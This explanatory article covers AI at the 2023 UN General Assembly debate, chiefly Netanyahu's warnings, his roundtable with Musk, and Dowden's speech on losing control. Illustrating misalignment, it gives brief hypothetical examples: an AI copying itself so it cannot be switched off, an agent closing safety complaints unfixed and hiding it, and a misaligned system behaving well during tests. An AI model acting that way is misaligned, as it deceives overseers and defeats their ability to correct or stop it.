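# Benjamin Netanyahu and Other Leaders on the Dangers of AI at the 2023 UN General Assembly

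## What is the UN general debate, and why did artificial intelligence come up in 2023?

The general debate of the United Nations General Assembly is a yearly round of speeches in which each member state addresses the Assembly. It takes place in New York every September, at the start of the Assembly's session, and many presidents and prime ministers speak in person. Artificial intelligence (AI) first became a common subject in the debate of 19 to 26 September 2023. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, warned of wars driven by AI and of machines that could come to control humans. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted a warning of human extinction. Other speakers worried about weapons, jobs, human rights, or poor countries missing the benefits.

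### How the debate works

In the UN general debate, each delegation delivers a prepared speech from the rostrum, with no discussion between speeches. UN Geneva's explainer *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* (2024) says it is "not really" a debate. A state that takes offence can use its right of reply at the end of the day, or its delegates can walk out of the hall. The Assembly does not vote on anything said in the speeches.

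The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, speaks first, before the debate formally begins. A handbook for delegates from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that his annual report on the UN's work is "technically, not part of the general debate". The verbatim record of 19 September 2023, the United Nations' *General Assembly Seventy-eighth session 4th plenary meeting* (2023), shows this order. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, introduced his report shortly after 9 a.m. under one agenda item, and Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, that year's president of the General Assembly, then opened the general debate under another. Diplo's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), a summary of the speeches from a foundation that trains diplomats, nonetheless treats Guterres's address as the opening speech.

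Brazil always speaks first among the member states, a custom that dates from years when no other state wanted to begin. The United States speaks second, as host country. For the other 191 members, the order depends largely on the speaker's rank. Kenji Nakano, who runs the UN office that draws up the list, described the method in IPS's *How a UN General Assembly Meeting is Organized* (2023). Each state submits three preferred times. Within each morning or afternoon meeting, heads of state speak first, then vice-presidents and crown princes or princesses, then heads of government. Geographical balance also affects the order. Three observers may also speak: the Holy See (the governing authority of the Catholic Church), the State of Palestine and the European Union.

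Speakers have a voluntary limit of fifteen minutes. A light on the rostrum turns yellow after fourteen minutes and red after fifteen, but nobody cuts a speaker off. The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi spoke for 100 minutes in 2009. Fidel Castro's four-and-a-half-hour speech in 1960 is the usual example of a long speech, but it was not part of the general debate, according to UNRIC's *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026), a guide from a UN information office. Even a long speech has to cover wars, the economy, the climate and disputes with neighbouring countries, so a paragraph on AI usually takes the place of a paragraph on something else.

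### Who is speaking, and for whom

A head of state represents the country and is usually a monarch or a president. A head of government leads the executive and is usually a prime minister. In Brazil and the United States, one person holds both offices. Israel and Britain separate them. In September 2023, Israel's head of state was President Isaac Herzog and its head of government was Netanyahu, while Britain's were King Charles III and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. A minister is a member of the government below its head, and the minister who speaks at the debate is most often the foreign minister. Dowden, as deputy prime minister, was a senior minister but did not lead the government. Some states leave the speech to their ambassador to the UN, a diplomat who speaks on instructions from home.

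For the 2023 debate, the UN's protocol office kept a list of every head of state, head of government and foreign minister, which staff used to identify speakers. The United Nations' *Arrangements for the high-level meetings and the general debate* (2023) also prescribed a ceremony for heads of state, with an escort into the hall and a welcome from the Assembly's president.

Protocol does not reliably reflect power, though. Herzog would outrank Netanyahu on the speakers' list, but his office is largely ceremonial, and Netanyahu directs policy. A head of government who raises a danger can usually order ministries to act on it. A minister can do so only within their own department or with colleagues' agreement, and an ambassador cannot.

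Heads of state or government are a minority of speakers in the general debate. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) covers 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014 and reports that heads of state or government made up 39 per cent of speakers on average. Vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and foreign ministers made up about 54 per cent, and ambassadors the remaining 7 per cent. A second tally in the paper gives 44 per cent for heads of state or government, but its figures add up to only 4,311 speeches. On either count, it is normal for a minister to speak, and it doesn't show that a government is treating the debate lightly.

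Political scientists have mostly inferred states' preferences from their votes in the Assembly, but Baturo and colleagues argue that speeches carry information that votes lack. Because votes help adopt or defeat resolutions, aid donors and allied blocs pressure governments over how they vote. They have less reason to interfere with speeches, which don't decide anything. Governments can also choose which subjects to raise in a speech and how long to spend on each, whereas they can vote only on what reaches the floor. A Finnish diplomat told the researchers that the general debate is "the one place where states can speak their mind".

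The same freedom lets a government name a danger in its speech without taking on any obligation to reduce it, and the government may have other reasons for naming it. Baturo and colleagues accept this and give an example. In 2012 President Barack Obama told the Assembly that the United States would do what it must to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. A year later he spoke of mutual respect and a peaceful solution, and it later came out that the two countries had been holding secret talks. His change of tone was part of a negotiation. Netanyahu also used the rostrum for effect in 2012, when he held up a cartoon of a bomb to warn about Iran's nuclear programme. A general debate speech is good evidence of what a government wanted others to hear, but other evidence is needed to show whether the government believed it or would spend money and political effort on it.

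### The debate of September 2023

The speeches ran from Tuesday 19 to Saturday 23 September and finished on Tuesday 26 September. There was no debate on the Sunday or on the Monday, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement. Meetings ran from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. with a 15-minute afternoon break, and the Assembly's rules required each day's list of speakers to be finished that day, however late it got.

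Every debate has an official theme, which speakers may ignore. The 2023 theme began "Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity" and called for faster action on the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, and its 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. It did not mention technology. The United Nations' *High-level Meetings of the 78th Session* (2023) lists official side meetings that week on development and its financing, climate, pandemics, health coverage, tuberculosis, nuclear weapons and preparations for a UN summit the following year, but none on AI.

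Those subjects and the war in Ukraine took up most of the speaking time. Guterres began with the floods that had killed thousands of people in Derna, Libya, nine days earlier, and called the warming planet "the most immediate threat to our future". Francis asked for a just peace in Ukraine and pointed to the war's effect on food and energy prices in poor countries. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, the first national speaker, talked about inequality and the 735 million people who go hungry.

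UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* describes a word analysis that the UN's communications department ran on the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers after the debate. Climate, development and peace were the top subjects worldwide, and Ukraine led among Eastern European states. AI was prominent in only one regional group, Western Europe and other Western states, alongside human rights and Ukraine. Word counts are a crude measure of concern, and Diplo records that speakers from Barbados, Ethiopia, Nepal and Somalia raised AI too. Still, the analysis helps show that AI was a new and secondary subject in 2023.

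### Why leaders were talking about AI

Guterres recalled that when he brought up AI in his 2017 speech to the Assembly, only two other leaders used the term. In 2023, more than 20 speakers had used it with a day of the debate still to run, according to the Associated Press report *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind* (Peltz, 2023).

The biggest cause was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It answers typed questions in fluent prose and can draft letters or computer code on request. Systems that produce new text or images are called generative AI. Researchers had been building them for years, but ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser try one, so ministers and voters could see for themselves what the technology did. Peltz says the release "turbocharged both excitement and anxieties about AI".

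Fears about AI soon included human extinction. In March 2023 the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many people who worked in the field signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

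The statement drew attention because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the world's two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in their discipline. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from the leadership of Meta, which owns Facebook, signed. MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction* reported that the statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of its release.

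The sentence is deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which said that people in the field found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Because it is so short, the statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, how likely that is, or what governments should do about it. People with very different theories could therefore sign it, and a politician could quote it without endorsing any theory.

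Some doubted the motives behind the warning. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. That suspicion is somewhat plausible for company executives, but much less so for the university scientists on the list, who included specialists in pandemics and climate change with no AI to sell.

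The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. The Council is responsible for international peace and security, and unlike the General Assembly, it can make decisions that bind member states. A former OpenAI executive who had left for a competitor told the Council that AI posed "potential threats to international peace, security and global stability", as quoted by Peltz. He said this was because the systems are unpredictable and people may misuse them. The meeting made AI a diplomatic issue for governments, alongside wars and weapons, two months before their leaders travelled to New York.

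By then, many of those leaders were already working on AI policy at home. Some governments had passed rules for AI, and others were drafting them. Days before the debate, American senators had met privately with technology executives and critics of the industry, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety. In his opening address, Guterres promised a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which would recommend how the world should govern the technology.

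### The vocabulary of AI danger

An existential danger is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, such as a nuclear war that left no survivors. The Derna flood, though terrible, was not existential in this sense. UN speakers often use the word more loosely. On the opening morning, Francis spoke of "the existential threats posed by sea-level rise", which can wipe out a small island state while the rest of humanity survives. A speaker who calls AI existential may therefore mean something short of human extinction.

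Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a program that runs a national electricity grid might start cutting off cities after copying itself onto so many machines that switching one off changes nothing. Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people intended it to pursue, can lead to loss of control, but milder forms of it are common. A video site may set its recommendation software to maximise viewing time, hoping to please its customers, and find that the software shows them videos that make them angry because anger keeps them watching. That software is misaligned, but the site's engineers have not lost control of it because they can still rewrite it.

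Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Newer models have since overtaken it, so a 2023 warning about frontier AI was as much about future models as about those then available.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. For example, a drone that circles above a road and fires at any vehicle its software classifies as a tank is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not, even if AI helps steer it. An autonomous weapon can alarm others even when it does exactly what its owner wants, so a speaker can fear such weapons without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

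For some governments, the main worry about AI was the digital divide, the gap between those who have access to digital technology and those who do not. During the week of the debate, Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, told an audience at the New York Public Library that the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they would get to use AI to lift their people and economies at the same pace as the West.

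## What did Netanyahu say about AI, and where did his warning come from?

Netanyahu addressed the Assembly on the morning of Friday 22 September 2023 and warned about AI at the end of his speech. He had said most of the warning four days earlier in California, in a live conversation with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and owner of X, formerly Twitter.

JTA's *Netanyahu touts prospects for an agreement with Saudi Arabia*, from a Jewish news agency, reports that Netanyahu spoke for 25 minutes, six of them on AI. Fox News (2023) said the AI remarks took up the "latter half" of the speech, which cannot be right. They run to about 600 words, enough for six minutes at a slow pace but not for the twelve that half the speech would take.

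### The speech, step by step

*PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*, the text from his office, begins with a story about Moses. As the people of Israel were about to enter the Promised Land, Moses told them they would find two mountains there, Gerizim for a blessing and Ebal for a curse, and that their choice between the two would decide their fate. Netanyahu first applied the story to the Middle East, where peace with Saudi Arabia was the blessing and a nuclear-armed Iran the curse. He then said the future would also depend on how people dealt with AI, which he called "perhaps the most consequential development of our time".

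The wording of what followed is fairly reliable. Digital Watch's *Imagine world of AI* has a transcript that Diplo's software produced from the recording, with a warning that it may contain errors. The transcript matches the quotations in JTA and Fox News except for small differences, such as "but" where both outlets have "yet". Checking the wording matters because Netanyahu misread one word elsewhere in the speech, and the mistake made headlines.

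Netanyahu began by saying that humanity took centuries to adapt to farming and decades to adapt to industry, and may have only a few years to adapt to AI. This is a claim about how fast societies must adjust their laws, schools and labour markets, not a forecast of when a dangerous machine will exist. The only evidence he offered for the "few years" was that each period is shorter than the last, which is weak support because there are only three periods and the third is a guess about the future.

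Netanyahu then listed five harms, giving each no more than a phrase: the disruption of democracy, the manipulation of minds, the "decimation" of jobs, the spread of crime, and the hacking of the systems that modern life depends on. He said these perils were "before us", which can mean that they are already here or that they lie ahead. His list included both kinds. Fraudsters were already using AI to imitate people's voices in 2023, but AI had not decimated employment anywhere.

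He said that "AI-driven wars that could achieve an unimaginable scale" were even more disturbing. He did not specify whether he meant wars that a machine starts, wars that people start and machines then fight too fast for anyone to stop, or just wars in which both armies use AI. Near the end of his speech, he said that AI must prevent wars "instead of starting them", which suggests the first meaning. But people also say that an assassination started the First World War, although it was governments that decided to fight. His words allow for a machine that begins a war by itself, but they don't show that he expected one.

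Netanyahu saw "perhaps" an even greater threat behind the wars, "that self-taught machines could eventually control humans instead of the other way around". "Self-taught" loosely describes how modern AI works. A system such as ChatGPT picks up patterns from huge amounts of text instead of following rules written out by engineers, and its makers cannot fully explain what it has learned. Netanyahu was describing a strong form of loss of control, in which people take direction from machines.

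He ranked this threat above war, even though he hedged it three times, with "perhaps", "could" and "eventually". The two are consistent, since the worst danger can also be the least certain. But he left out nearly everything a listener would need to judge the threat: how machines would gain such power, why they would use it against people's wishes, how likely this was and roughly when it might happen. He did not mention human extinction.

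Netanyahu was just as brief about the remedy, saying that the world's leading nations, "however competitive", had to address the dangers quickly and together so that an AI utopia did not turn into an AI dystopia. Later he asked world leaders to shape the coming changes responsibly and ethically. He proposed no treaty, agency, inspection or limit on development, and he did not mention the Advisory Body that Guterres had promised at the Assembly that Tuesday.

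Then he described the benefits in detail. AI might crack the genetic code, lengthen life by decades and tailor medicine to each patient's genes. Robots would help care for the old, and self-driving vehicles above, on and below the ground would end traffic jams. People would have personal education throughout life, boundless clean energy, and enough food and goods to end hunger, and they would travel beyond the Earth. Netanyahu began eight of these sentences with "imagine" and joked that he sounded like a John Lennon song.

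In Diplo's transcript, Netanyahu spends about 175 words on the benefits of AI and about 85 on its dangers, including 30 on the threat of machines controlling humans. These counts understate his emphasis on the dangers, which he put first and used as his reason for asking leaders to act. The benefits he listed were ones nobody in the hall would object to.

He also said that, "for good or bad", a handful of nations would lead the development of AI, and that Israel was already among them. Four days earlier he had told Musk, more modestly, that Israel was an AI player and could become a big one. He closed the UN speech by praising human intuition and empathy, which he said no machine could replace, and returned to Moses and the choice between blessing and curse.

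### The conversation with Elon Musk

On Monday 18 September, Netanyahu met Musk at Tesla's factory in Fremont, near San Francisco, and X broadcast their talk live. The two men spoke alone for the first 36 minutes, according to the transcript in Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* (2023). Greg Brockman and Max Tegmark then joined them for a 50-minute roundtable, which Rev's *AI Safety Panel* (2023) covers. Brockman was the president and a co-founder of OpenAI. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to make AI safe.

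The guests disagreed. Tegmark, like Musk, had signed the pause letter of March 2023, and he thought humans would very likely go extinct if they waited to see what AI did. Brockman opposed the pause and wanted to move quickly towards AI's benefits, though he accepted that AI might destroy more jobs than it created. Musk called AI "potentially the biggest civilizational threat", but he had founded an AI company that summer.

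JTA described Netanyahu's UN remarks as "largely reprising" what he had told Musk, and the two texts bear this out.

| Subject | To Musk, 18 September | To the UN, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Moses, the blessing and the curse | The same, for the whole speech |
| Time to adapt | Centuries for farming, perhaps a century for industry, a few years for AI | Centuries, decades, a few years |
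| Harms | Democracy, minds, crime | The same, plus jobs and hacking |
| War | AI-driven wars that "go uncontrollable" | AI-driven wars of "an unimaginable scale" |
| Machines controlling humans | The last item in a list | A greater threat than war |
| Benefits | Longer life, tailored medicine, care robots, abundant goods, no traffic jams | The same, plus education, clean energy and space |
| Remedy | A plan in three layers | Leading nations must act together |

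Netanyahu credited Musk with two of these ideas. He introduced the idea of machines controlling humans as "what you said just now", referring to Musk's question about whether computers or people would be in charge once computers were far cleverer. He also named Musk as the source of the phrase "the end of scarcity", which he used again at the UN. Some of the additions echo the roundtable, where Brockman compared AI to a devoted personal teacher in any subject and Tegmark said he wanted life to flourish beyond this planet.

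Musk was not the speech's only source, and his influence probably worked over several months rather than in one afternoon. In Fremont, Netanyahu told him that he had been thinking about how to control AI ever since they first spoke about it, and that he had read books on the subject, including one by Tegmark. Netanyahu also arrived with the Moses story and a well-ordered list of blessings and curses, so his staff may already have drafted the UN speech, and he may have been trying out the material for the first time with Musk.

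On Monday, Netanyahu told Musk that the worst thing about AI was the speed of change. At the UN on Friday, he ranked machines controlling humans, an idea he had called "the stuff of science fiction," above every other danger.

### What he left out at the UN

In Fremont, Netanyahu described a rough plan for controlling AI. He would begin with friendly, technically advanced states, which he called the "like-minded smarts". They would agree on a code of ethics and conduct, much as states already cooperate on civil aviation, and he thought this would be fairly easy.

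Netanyahu compared the AI rivalry between major powers to the nuclear one. In his view, fear of mutual destruction, rather than treaties, had kept the nuclear peace for 75 years. Without a code of conduct for AI, he said, the major powers faced "mutually assured chaos", in which one side strikes, the other responds, and a runaway chain of events leaves everybody worse off. This scenario, the closest he came to explaining an AI-driven war, starts with one side striking the other rather than with a machine rebelling.

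Netanyahu considered rogue states, crime syndicates, runaway companies and lone individuals the hardest case, and asked Musk whether anyone could police them. Musk thought it was possible, at least for the most powerful systems. He said a data centre that uses 100 megawatts of electricity gives off 100 megawatts of heat, which an infrared camera in space could detect. Netanyahu compared this with uranium enrichment, which needs large plants that other states can trace, and thought it was good news that so few actors could build advanced AI. The comparison holds for anyone who builds such a system from scratch, but it is weaker for a thief who copies a finished one, because running a model takes far less equipment than creating it.

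Netanyahu said none of this to the General Assembly. Six minutes would hardly have been enough time, and he may also have seen little to gain from telling the 193 member states that most of them were not among the like-minded smarts.

Netanyahu's speech on Friday also did not explain why AI might cause human extinction, although he had asked to hear the argument. At the roundtable, Tegmark compared humans to rainforest trees that trust their own cleverness to stop loggers who think vastly faster than they do. Netanyahu restated the argument, saying that machines far more intelligent than people might not value human existence and would "basically program us out". Tegmark agreed that it would be a very bad idea to create entities that were much more powerful than people and did not share human goals, a danger known as misalignment.

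Netanyahu understood the argument, but it's less clear how far he accepted it. Earlier in the roundtable he had said the problem was "not really extinction", before asking Tegmark to explain why he feared it. He seemed more troubled by what people would live for if machines did all the work. He said life is a struggle and humans have always defined themselves by it. On the largest questions about machine intelligence and humanity's future, he said he would like to think there were "about six years" left.

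Netanyahu was firmer about what governments should do. Tegmark wanted to pause the riskiest work and make companies prove that powerful systems were safe before release, as drug makers have to do. Netanyahu asked who would set the standards, and later dismissed the pause, saying "we ain't going to get it". He said nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, so the only course was to "accelerate our own efforts" and work with like-minded states. In the same answer, he praised Israel's military AI for finding and training talent quickly.

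That answer affects how to read the UN speech, in which Netanyahu said the leading nations must cooperate "however competitive" they were. He was not asking them to stop competing. A leader can sincerely fear that machines will take control and still want to build them faster if he believes that others will build them anyway.

At the roundtable he pressed hardest on economics. He said he supported free markets but wanted to stop monopolies, and he worried that a few trillion-dollar companies would gather wealth and power. If AI destroyed many more jobs than it created, he said, governments would have to change their economic policies and make sure that people without work had a decent living. In the Fortune article *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates*, Daniel (2023) called him "a remarkably level-headed critic". JTA described him as sitting on the sidelines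 while the experts paid him little attention. But he asks many of the questions in the transcript, and Brockman agrees with him that societies should counter a tendency for the rich to get richer.

In Fremont, Netanyahu also said that the concentration of AI in a few countries would widen the gap between "the haves and the have-nots" and cause "tremendous instability". On Friday he spoke at the UN to representatives of many of the have-nots. He again said that a few nations would lead in AI, but this time he presented it as a point of Israeli pride and assured his audience that Israel's AI would help all humanity.

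### What he had said earlier in 2023

Netanyahu had talked about AI in public for at least three months before the speech. He telephoned Musk on Sunday 4 June and spoke by phone the next day to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was visiting Israel. Al-Monitor's *Israel’s Netanyahu calls Elon Musk, Sam Altman, pledges national AI strategy* (2023) reported that Altman met President Herzog in person, but not Netanyahu.

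According to Netanyahu's account, published by the Jewish news service JNS, Musk spoke at length about the need for governments to understand AI's opportunities and dangers, and about Israel's chance to become a significant power in the field. "I am certain that this is true and we will do it," Netanyahu said of Israel's prospects. He promised to assemble experts to write a national strategy and to repeat the country's success in cyber technology. Musk replied publicly, thanking Netanyahu for "recognizing concerns about safety of digital superintelligence", as quoted by United with Israel. Netanyahu had evidently listened to Musk's fears by June, but his own reported words were mostly about speed and national advantage.

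He raised the same subjects on 7 August, when he told visiting Democrats from the US House of Representatives that technology was changing at a "geometric pace", with effects on society, the economy, foreign relations and security. All Israel News used his ambition for Israel as its headline, *Israel will become a world leader in AI, Netanyahu tells US delegation* (2023).

Jobs were a regular theme too. An interviewer for Israel Hayom (2024), an Israeli newspaper, recalled that Netanyahu had often spoken about AI before the war that began in October 2023, and had voiced concern about lost jobs. The UN speech combined his older worries about speed and jobs with a newer one about machines in control, which he stated most clearly that September, after months of contact with Musk.

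### How the press received the speech

Most of the coverage was about the Middle East. Jewish Insider's *Netanyahu bullish on Saudi normalization in U.N. General Assembly speech* (2023) led with the prospect of diplomatic relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, then mentioned AI and Iran as threats he had warned about. JTA led with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinians. Netanyahu had encouraged this focus by holding up a map of the region and drawing a trade route across it with a red marker.

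A slip of the tongue drew more of the attention. Netanyahu said that Iran must face "a credible, nuclear threat", which sounded like a threat to use nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having any. JNS's *In UN speech, Netanyahu threatens Iran with ‘credible nuclear threat’* (2023) included a senior adviser's explanation that the prepared text had "a credible military threat" and that Netanyahu stood by that text.

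Outlets that did lead with AI could emphasize either its dangers or its benefits, drawing on the same six minutes of the speech. Fox News returned to the speech the following week with a report that opened with the danger of devastating high-tech wars. All Israel News' *Mankind should pursue 'AI utopia,' Netanyahu tells UN* (2023) put the end of scarcity in its headline and the possible dystopia in the line below.

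A few writers treated the passage as a serious statement. Digital Watch said that Netanyahu stood out among leaders in the debate for his strong focus on digital topics. *Did Benjamin Netanyahu turn AI into a nuclear weapon?*, Jaffe-Hoffman's analysis in the Jerusalem Post, took his central message to be that AI, like any weapon, needs careful handling. That reading fits what he said about war better than what he said about self-taught machines, because a weapon is dangerous in its owner's hands, whereas Netanyahu was imagining machines that their owners no longer effectively controlled.

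People who work on the risks of AI had noticed Netanyahu a few days before. Trazzi (2023), in *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety*, a post on an online forum about doing good effectively, thought that nothing revolutionary had come out of the roundtable but that Netanyahu seemed to take the risk seriously. One reader feared that Netanyahu's interest might do more harm than good because he focused on competition, which was a reasonable fear given his remarks about acceleration.

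Critics who suspected a publicity exercise were referring to the Musk meeting, not the UN speech. *Netanyahu meets Musk was pure public relations*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, argued that both men were trying to repair damaged images. It pointed out that they never discussed Musk investing in Israel, although this was one of Netanyahu's stated reasons for the trip. Musk faced accusations of antisemitism after weeks of attacks on the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group. Netanyahu faced protests, some of them outside the factory, over his government's plan to weaken Israel's Supreme Court. Jewish Insider's *Netanyahu to Musk, during Silicon Valley meeting* (2023) noted that the live audience consisted almost entirely of people travelling with the prime minister.

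Someone could bring the same charge against the UN speech. Protesters had gathered outside the UN too, and JTA observed that Netanyahu never mentioned the court plan. He could sound like a statesman on AI without having to defend anything. But he had little reason to raise a domestic dispute before the Assembly, and if he wanted to change the subject, Saudi Arabia was a far better choice. A desire for good publicity may explain why he appeared with Musk, but not why he then warned of machines controlling humans, when ending on the benefits alone would have been more cheerful.

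Back in Israel, he presented AI mainly as an opportunity. On 27 September, five days after the speech, he said that he would soon appoint a manager for a national AI plan and that the goal was to make Israel the "No. 3 country in the world" in the field, according to Fox News. He had told the roundtable to expect a national policy within a few months. Almost three years later, Nagel (2026) reported the launch of an AI plan whose funding was still in doubt, in *Netanyahu government launches AI plan amid doubts over budget, infrastructure*.

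## What did the United Kingdom say about losing control of AI?

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, addressed the Assembly on the evening of 22 September 2023, hours after Netanyahu. He began with the earthquake in Morocco, the flood in Libya, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine, then spoke about AI for the rest of the speech, calling it "the biggest transformation the world has known". In the government's text, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), about 1,700 of the roughly 1,900 words are about AI, nearly three times as many as Netanyahu used on the subject. The speech lasted 19 minutes and 19 seconds, according to the UN's video record, *United Kingdom* (2023).

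Dowden mentioned loss of control only once, when he listed the "most serious possible risks" that Britain's AI Safety Summit would look at that November: threats to biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs), cyber attacks, and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023), a news agency report on a British radio station's website, took its headline from that phrase and said he had "laid out a dystopian future", though he hadn't described one. The United Nations' own summary of the meeting introduced him with "On a positive note" and led with what he said about AI's benefits.

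### How he argued that AI was dangerous

Dowden started with harms that people were already causing with AI. Teenagers were hacking bank details, terrorists were targeting government systems, criminals were deceiving voters with fake videos and automated accounts, and some states were suppressing their own people. He then said that governments also had to think about "agentic" frontier AI, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself. For example, an agentic system might book a whole trip, while a chatbot would only suggest hotels. Dowden worried about agents that surpass humanity's collective intelligence and that nobody understands.

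He said that many people argue AI's creators "don't even know how it works", and that they can't explain what it does or predict what it will do. This is partly true. Engineers know how they train a model, but training produces billions of numbers, and they mostly can't tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. If a model were dangerous, its makers might therefore not find out by inspecting it, though their ignorance doesn't show that it is dangerous.

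Dowden added that the "stated aim" of the leading companies was to build superintelligence, and that some of the people working on it thought it was only a few years away. He didn't name the companies or the people, and "some" could mean a small minority. But his argument doesn't depend much on the date. If companies cannot explain the systems they have now and succeed in building one that is cleverer than any human, they would understand it even less, and it could outwit them.

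The argument lacks a reason why such a system would act against people's wishes. Dowden referred to one possible reason, misalignment, but did not explain it.

### Misuse, misadventure and misalignment

Dowden said the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He did not define these terms.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. For example, a terrorist might ask a model how to make a virus more infectious and get a correct answer. The danger here comes from the model doing what its user wants.

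Misadventure is an accident. Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends drug doses, and its developers trained it only on adults' records. A doctor who relies on it to treat a small child may give an overdose because the software was not suited to children. The doctor meant no harm, and the software was not pursuing a goal of its own.

In misalignment, the system itself pursues the wrong goal. Suppose managers who want a safer factory tell an AI agent to reduce the number of open safety complaints, and the agent closes them all without fixing anything. The managers would reopen the complaints if they noticed, so hiding what it had done would help the agent keep the number low. A much more capable agent might also stop the managers from switching it off, and they would then have lost control of it.

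In misuse, the user aims at the harmful result. In misalignment, the AI system does, and in misadventure, nobody does. Each risk needs different safeguards. Police work and limits on access help against misuse, and better instructions for doctors would help prevent a misadventure like the overdose. Neither does much about misalignment, because developers first have to find out what a system has learned to pursue, so the ignorance Dowden described matters most there. He said that all three risks "therefore" followed from this ignorance, but that is wrong for misuse, since a terrorist could get help from a system that its makers understood perfectly.

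Nearly all of Dowden's examples were of misuse, including the hackers, the deceived voters and two of the three risks on the summit's list. He gave no example of misadventure or misalignment, so a listener who didn't already know those terms would have understood misuse much better.

### Why he thought a pause was unrealistic

The open letter of March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause. Dowden referred to "entreaties" from some experts earlier in the year, but said he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". His reason was that a global race had begun, and companies and countries would push "as far and fast as possible". A company or country that stops by itself loses ground to its rivals.

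Dowden's argument was that a pause would not happen, which leaves open whether it would be a good idea. He did not discuss what six months might have achieved. He also exaggerated what the letter's supporters would need to believe when he said there was "no future" in which AI did not develop at an extraordinary pace, because a technology can stop for six months and still develop extraordinarily fast over ten years. He was right that a pause would not happen. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article on whether states must regulate AI, notes that none followed the letter.

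The race is also a problem for Dowden's own proposals. If companies refuse to pause because their rivals won't, they have the same motive to resist any safety rule that slows them down. And if states could agree on common rules and check that everyone obeyed them, they could perhaps agree on a short pause too. The best reply is that a few weeks of outside testing would set a company back much less than a six-month pause, so governments have a better chance of getting every company to accept it. Britain could also begin testing without a global agreement, provided that companies gave it access to their models.

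Dowden wanted governments to make rules for AI while companies were developing it, because development would not pause for regulation. He said leaders had responded to past inventions with "retrospective regulation", and that global regulation of AI was already falling behind. He wanted lawmakers to consult developers and academics to understand the risks in advance. Britain would work through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 group of large economies discussed AI. He did not say what the rules should be, and he proposed no licences for developers, limits on the power of their models or penalties.

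He was more specific about who should do the checking. He praised tech companies for making voluntary safety commitments but said they "must not mark their own homework". The words of his next point are out of order on the government's website, but LBC's *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN* (2023), a preview of the speech, has a clearer version: "only nation states can provide reassurance" that the most significant national security concerns have been dealt with. This is reasonable for some risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, because testing for them may require secret knowledge that a government has and a company lacks.

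Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to do this work. Its members and advisers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. The Taskforce was learning "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave to find its faults before anyone else does. Dowden called the Taskforce the first body of its kind in the world and hoped it would become permanent and offer its services abroad.

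Outside testers would be more independent than a company's own staff, but they would not understand the models any better. If nobody can explain or predict what a model does, testers can find bad behavior but cannot rule it out. Red-teaming therefore works better for detecting the risk of misuse than misalignment. Testers can ask a model for help with a virus and see whether it refuses, but a badly misaligned system might behave well throughout the test.

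### Did he answer the charge of science fiction?

Dowden said some people would call these warnings sensationalist or say they belonged in science fiction. In reply, he read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which he attributed to "hundreds of AI developers, experts and academics". He added that he did not claim to be an expert, but governments would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril.

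As a minister with no technical training, he had good reason to rely on others. Earlier in the speech he had compared the present to the moment before Tim Berners-Lee sent the first email, but Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, which came after email. The statement was a good choice if he wanted to show that the fear was not just a film plot, because eminent scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed it.

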